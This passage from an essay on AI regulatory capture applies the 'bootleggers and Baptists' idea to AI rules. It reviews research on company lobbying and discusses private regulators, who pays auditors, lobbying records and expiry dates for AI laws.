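| What it controls | The equipment in new power stations | The amount of each group of harmful chemicals that countries produce and use |
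| Choice of method | None, since even clean coal needs a scrubber | Any replacement, or none |
| Existing producers | Old power stations avoid the requirement | Existing production has to fall |
| How the suspected bootlegger profits | Power stations keep buying dirty coal | Customers stop buying CFCs and buy something else |

The table's last row probably matters most. Producers of high-sulphur coal profited only if power stations kept burning the fuel that caused the problem, whereas a seller of CFC replacements profits only if the rule works and people stop using CFCs.

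The treaty had some of the features that worry Yandle. It measured each country's cuts against its 1986 production, which helps existing producers, and Yandle warns that a simple limit on output can also benefit bootleggers, as the logging limits benefited Weyerhaeuser. Existing producers may have profited from the treaty even though it was a good one.

Yandle's writing on climate policy has a similar contrast. In 1998 some members of Congress wanted to end a subsidy of 5.4 cents a gallon for fuel containing corn ethanol. The National Corn Growers Association began presenting ethanol as an answer to global warming, and the subsidy survived. The growers would have collected it whether or not ethanol helped the climate. The same year the oil company Shell left a lobbying group that opposed the Kyoto climate treaty, and Shell's chairman said the company was promoting natural gas in countries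 with large coal reserves. Shell also stood to gain, but by replacing coal with a fuel that emits less carbon.

The same question applies to AI rules. A careful AI company benefits from strict liability only as long as it has fewer accidents than its competitors. A ban on open-weight models would help a company that sells access to closed ones, whether or not the open models were dangerous. An auditor collects a fee whether or not the audit finds anything. These examples show where a backer's interest is likely to pull a rule away from its purpose, but they don't show that liability is a better policy than audits.

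### Research on capture in AI policy

Most of the research on AI companies' influence has found them pushing for weaker rules. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts came from Congress, universities, research organisations, think tanks and a foundation, and a few were in Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered.

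Experts in 15 of the 17 sessions named agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss. Thirteen named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and ten named influence over academic research. Most worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three raised competition between companies, and two of those doubted it mattered much. One said AI companies weren't yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. The other said legal barriers to entry are irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

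Both doubts have since weakened. Anthropic now reportedly makes a profit, and a licensing agency could keep out even a company that can afford the training.

The interviews record what informed outsiders believed before any US state had passed a law on frontier models, and the prepared list may have prompted some answers. Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. Wei and colleagues also warn that people with their own interests sometimes allege capture, and they cite Andreessen among others.

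In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and ignoring existing laws, and searched for them in 100 news articles. Two researchers labelled each article separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The team counted 249 instances. The most common justification from companies and officials was that regulation stifles innovation, and all 11 recurring arguments were for avoiding, delaying or loosening regulation.

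These counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. They found lobbying in 40 percent of the 25 articles from a collection made by experts, but in only 3 percent of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. Before they talked, the two researchers had no label in common for 35 of the 100 articles. Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, but they say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or whether it changes any law. A company that quietly supported a strict rule to hurt a rival might not appear in this study.

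*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, argues that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. It predicts that other groups threatened by AI, including universities, health care, banks, lawyers and the media, would put pressure on a regulator. A profession that wants to keep AI out of its work and cites its clients' safety would fit Yandle's idea of a bootlegger fairly well, but critics who look only at AI companies would overlook it.

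Companies might also capture regulators by flooding them with information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on 2,664 public comments to US federal agencies on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. They used a language model to extract each comment's cited sources and checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work.

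These results are evidence against the idea that companies bury officials in technical documents, at least in public comments. They are weaker evidence about influence. An AI company's most valuable information is how its own models behave, and it can share that information without citing anything, or withhold it. Experts in nine of Wei and colleagues' sessions mentioned companies controlling information, and one pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Tran and colleagues also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change in the binding text. Private conversations, meanwhile, can presumably influence a rule without being cited.

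Guha and colleagues ask which kinds of rule are most exposed to capture. They analyse the law and technology of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, but have no new data on lobbying. Disclosure works only if officials have the skill to check what companies tell them. Registration could show the government who is building what, though the criteria may miss dangerous models. They call licensing "particularly susceptible to capture" and cite research that links doctors' lobbying to a higher chance that a state will license health-care occupations. AI would make this worse, because developers update their models often, and each decision about whether an update needs a new licence is another opportunity to lobby. How well auditing works depends on who chooses and pays the auditor.

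### Performance standards

Performance standards, which specify a result rather than a method, work well for sulphur dioxide because instruments can measure it at the chimney. They are harder to write for AI. A crash test imitates the accidents cars have, but Guha and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) suggest splitting regulation between the government and private regulators. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent bank transactions, and license the private regulators. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of them. The regulators would compete to find the best methods, and the government would check whether they achieved the results. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer, though he and Hadfield first published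 the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

Companies would have a reason to choose a lenient regulator, as banks had when they paid for credit ratings before 2008. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch this by auditing results. That should work for fraud, which happens every day, but not for a catastrophe that may never happen, because a careless regulator would have the same record as a careful one until the catastrophe happened. For the worst risks, the government would have to judge regulators by testing the models, and someone would have to write the tests. A performance standard therefore moves the lobbying from the choice of technology to the choice of test. That is still an improvement, because a competitor can pass a test with its own method.

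### Publicly funded expertise

Officials who can run their own tests depend less on companies. Wei and colleagues recommend full funding for NIST, the federal standards agency, along with public computing infrastructure and independent money for universities, think tanks and auditors. One of their interviewees said that some government jobs have no public funding, so outsiders pay for them, and those outsiders can include companies. The former congressional staffer noticed that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to support the most extreme regulation. Experts may know better which rules would fail, but if industry helps to pay for them, nobody can be sure that this explains their views.

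Regulators need more than money to gain the expertise. Strict limits on moving between government and industry would discourage officials from pleasing a future employer, but would also put off some of the people the government most needs to hire. Even skilled officials at a public laboratory can test only released models unless developers give them access to unreleased ones. This is why Wei and colleagues also want reporting requirements, which would let regulators check what companies tell them.

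Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* mentions two of the lessons, which are to separate public from private interests and to make binding rules for contact between government and industry. Tobacco is an imperfect model because officials can regulate cigarettes with little help from cigarette companies, but they can't learn what an unreleased AI model does without talking to its developer. Rules that put those conversations on the record would therefore suit AI better than rules that prevent them.

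### Who pays the auditor

Guha and colleagues borrow a definition from financial auditing, under which an auditor is independent if it gets nothing from the company except the audit fee. They also describe a stronger kind, in which the auditor takes no money from the company at all, as with a government inspector. The Illinois law, which makes a large developer hire its own auditor, requires only something like the weaker kind. An auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be agreeable, even if it has no other interest in the company.

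In an experiment that Guha and colleagues cite, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed how polluting factories in India were audited. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. AI audits would be harder to recheck, because checking a developer's safety plan takes more judgment than measuring smoke, but an auditor chosen and paid by the developer would have much the same incentive to report favorably.

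Illinois could copy this without a new tax. Large developers already have to pay a share of the cost of running the law, so the state could assign auditors itself and pay them from the same fees. An auditor also needs standards that the company didn't write. New York City twice postponed enforcing its law requiring bias audits of hiring software because so many people commented and asked what the audits had to cover.

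### Open lobbying records

Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that disclosure would be enough by itself. One thought that requiring lobbyists to disclose their meetings with policymakers would help slightly. Another was more hopeful and pointed to US laws on lobbying and foreign agents that officials strictly enforce.

Records can let outsiders compare a company's private requests with its public ones. Perrigo did this with OpenAI's white paper for the EU, but the story appeared six days after the European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act. Records would be more useful if officials had to publish proposed wording and its proposer's name before the vote. New Yorkers would then know who wanted the audits taken out of the RAISE Act. Companies could still lobby by telephone or through a trade group, so the duty to record these requests would have to fall on the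 official.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date is a weaker defence against bootleggers, who like rules that last, than it sounds. Supporters of the rule have to win the argument again, but the same interests come back for the renewal. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by a former US regulator, reports that companies generally favour less regulation, but that coalitions of bootleggers and Baptists often resist removing particular rules. A company that has paid to comply with a rule may not want newcomers to escape it.

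An expiry date also helps the rule's opponents in Congress, because the 41 senators who can block a new AI safety law could end an existing one by blocking its renewal. They would probably find this easiest after several years without a serious incident, though the law might be the reason there were none.

The Montreal Protocol has a better arrangement. The treaty doesn't expire, but since 1990 its members have had to review its limits at least every four years using new scientific and economic information, and they have tightened them several times. An AI law could review its threshold the same way, since a figure based on revenue or computing power soon goes out of date. The companies just above and below the threshold would lobby hardest over the new number, so the review should start from a figure that someone else proposes.
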